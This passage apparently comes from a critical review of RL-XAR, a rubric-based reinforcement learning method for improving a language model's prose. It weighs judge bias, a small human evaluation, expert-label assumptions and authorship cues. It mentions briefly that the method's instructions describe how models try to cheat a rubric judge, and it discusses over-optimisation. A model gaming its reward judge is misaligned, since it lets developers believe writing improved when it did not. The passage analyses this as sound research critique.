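A lack of knowledge seems a likelier explanation for the weaker results on Wikipedia sections than the judge used in training, which Li and colleagues partly blame. With the training rubrics, that judge measured a gap of 1.10 between experts and a model on Wikipedia sections, while GPT-5.6 measured 2.64. But on stories, where training raised the score a lot, the judge also measured only about half the gap that GPT-5.6 did (2.22 compared with 4.52). A novel or a paper supplies much of what the next passage needs, whereas a writer must already know the facts about an obscure Wikipedia subject, and a rubric can reward accurate details without teaching the policy what they are.

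The results still depend on the judge. When Qwen3.5-27B itself applied the revised rubrics, it ranked the paper sections correctly but scored the model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the experts'. A rubric may help a weak judge, as it did in the medical experiments, but it can't make the judge notice everything the criteria describe.

### Thirty-eight human judgements

In their own blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the trained version of Qwen to the untrained one, 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories. They found that the untrained model often wrote mini-papers and filled its stories with weak similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

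Scores this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance. If the comparisons were independent, the true preference for the trained version would probably lie between 65% and 99% for papers and above 75% for stories. A larger problem is that the judges had designed the method, so they knew which faults it was meant to remove and could probably guess which version was which. Authors are experts on their own papers, but outside readers would be a better test of whether the writing improved.

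The comparisons also don't show how the trained policy measures up to an expert or a leading model. In September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the paper's authors, announced the work by claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", where "slop" means poor machine-written text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that this claim rested on 38 human judgements. The results support the much narrower claim that training removed some conspicuous faults from one mid-sized model.

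### Is the expert's text always better?

RL-XAR replaces individual labels with an assumption about every pair, so its labels are only as good as the choice of expert texts. Prize committees and Wikipedia's editors provided outside evidence of quality for two of the tasks. For the paper rubrics, a language model rated 400 papers and the researchers used the 13 it rated highest. Using a model to choose the texts may introduce some circularity, but the risk is lower because the model compared papers with each other, not with machine-written text. Any general bias toward machine prose should therefore have mattered less.

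The choice of papers clearly affects the signal. When the researchers grouped papers by writing quality, the best-written ones scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's versions under the revised rubrics, the middle group 0.95 and the worst 0.37. A developer who used ordinary papers would have a much smaller gap to learn from, and in some pairs GPT-5.6's version would score higher than the paper.

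As models improve, labelling the human passage as better in every pair will produce more errors. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the majority vote of three experts on each pair from a contest in which trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the AI had only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI passage in 62% after the AI was fine-tuned on the author's books, so the rule would have mislabelled most of the pairs after fine-tuning. Scattered labelling errors mostly weaken a reward, but labels that are wrong more often than right would train the policy to write worse.

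The human writers in that study were imitating the authors, so the result doesn't show that the AI could beat the authors themselves. The assumption is safer for a Nobel laureate's own prose than for a talented student's imitation of it.

The assumption also favours the taste of experts over that of general readers, who preferred the AI passages even before fine-tuning. For stories, it may favour older styles too, since most novels out of copyright are old. A policy could then earn reward for period style that a modern editor would cut.

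### Authorship or quality

A search for whatever separates human from machine writing could pick up signs of authorship unrelated to quality. To reduce this risk, the researchers told the optimiser to widen the gap only for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They gave it only scores, criteria and short explanations, not the passages, so it would have had trouble finding a telltale word or punctuation mark.

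The results for papers of different quality are the best evidence that the rubrics measure more than authorship. People wrote all of those papers, so rubrics that only detected authorship should have scored them above GPT-5.6 by similar margins. As further evidence, the judge gave the policy the same score with or without its long sentences, even though those sentences made its writing easier to distinguish from the novelists'.

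The second set of paper rubrics is more troubling because it scored eight of the ten models in the comparison above the experts. One of the eight was the untrained Qwen, which the first and third sets placed well below the experts. This means the second set wasn't detecting human authorship, but it wasn't a good general measure of quality either. Its criteria described the faults of one policy after one round of training, so it is useful for correcting that policy but a poor choice for ranking other writers.

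Some of the learned rules also turn a difference in average behaviour into a strict requirement. Models put too many details into abstracts, so the revised instructions allow abstracts to mention broad gains but forbid exact results. Yet the abstract of *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* includes 82.7% and 62%, which many readers would look for first. A judge applying the rule would cap that abstract's score. Experts averaged 5.0 out of 10 under the revised rubrics, which suggests that they often break such rules too.

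A rubric that mentions typical machine writing could also encourage the judge to guess who wrote a passage. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) showed people and language models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with true, false or no authorship labels. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human-written, and the models did so more strongly. RL-XAR's judge sees no labels, but the revised instructions describe at length how "models" try to cheat. If that language were included in the rubric, the judge might mark down anything that seemed machine-made.

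Quality and authorship also overlap, so a reward that responds to both can still help. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the fine-tuning that won over expert readers also cut the share of AI passages flagged by a detector from 97% to 3%. Removing the signs of machine authorship may have made the passages better, or at least better liked. But before fine-tuning, clichés and the other measured style features explained only about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' preferences. A rubric that only banned clichés would therefore probably miss most of what the experts disliked.

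### Going beyond the examples

Li and colleagues want a reward that could lead to superhuman writing. They argue that a model trained to predict text tends to match the quality of the text it continues, and that rewards from ordinary annotators are limited by how well those annotators can judge writing. A rubric removes one limit, because a policy can score higher on it than the expert did, and the experts' average of 5.0 leaves plenty of room to do so. A policy could learn restraint from one author and precision from another, and apply both in every section, which few authors manage.

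Repeatedly searching for criteria on which the novelists beat the policy makes it harder for the policy to surpass them. Suppose the policy learns to write better endings than the novelists. In the next round, the optimiser must still find criteria on which the novelists win, which favours dropping endings from the rubric or treating the policy's endings as a fault. Only the instruction to look for genuine quality discourages this. A GAN has the same limit, since its generator succeeds by producing pictures that the discriminator can't tell from photographs, and a more beautiful picture that looked unlike a photograph would fail. If the search ran to its end, the policy would match its examples but not surpass them. Stopping earlier lets the policy improve further on a fixed rubric, but risks over-optimisation.

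Neither group of researchers has asked human readers to compare its trained model's writing with the original expert passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided this comparison because judges might have recognised the published passages or found them online. A comparison using unpublished passages and independent expert readers would solve that problem, and could show whether a policy writes better than its examples or has only learned to satisfy a rubric.
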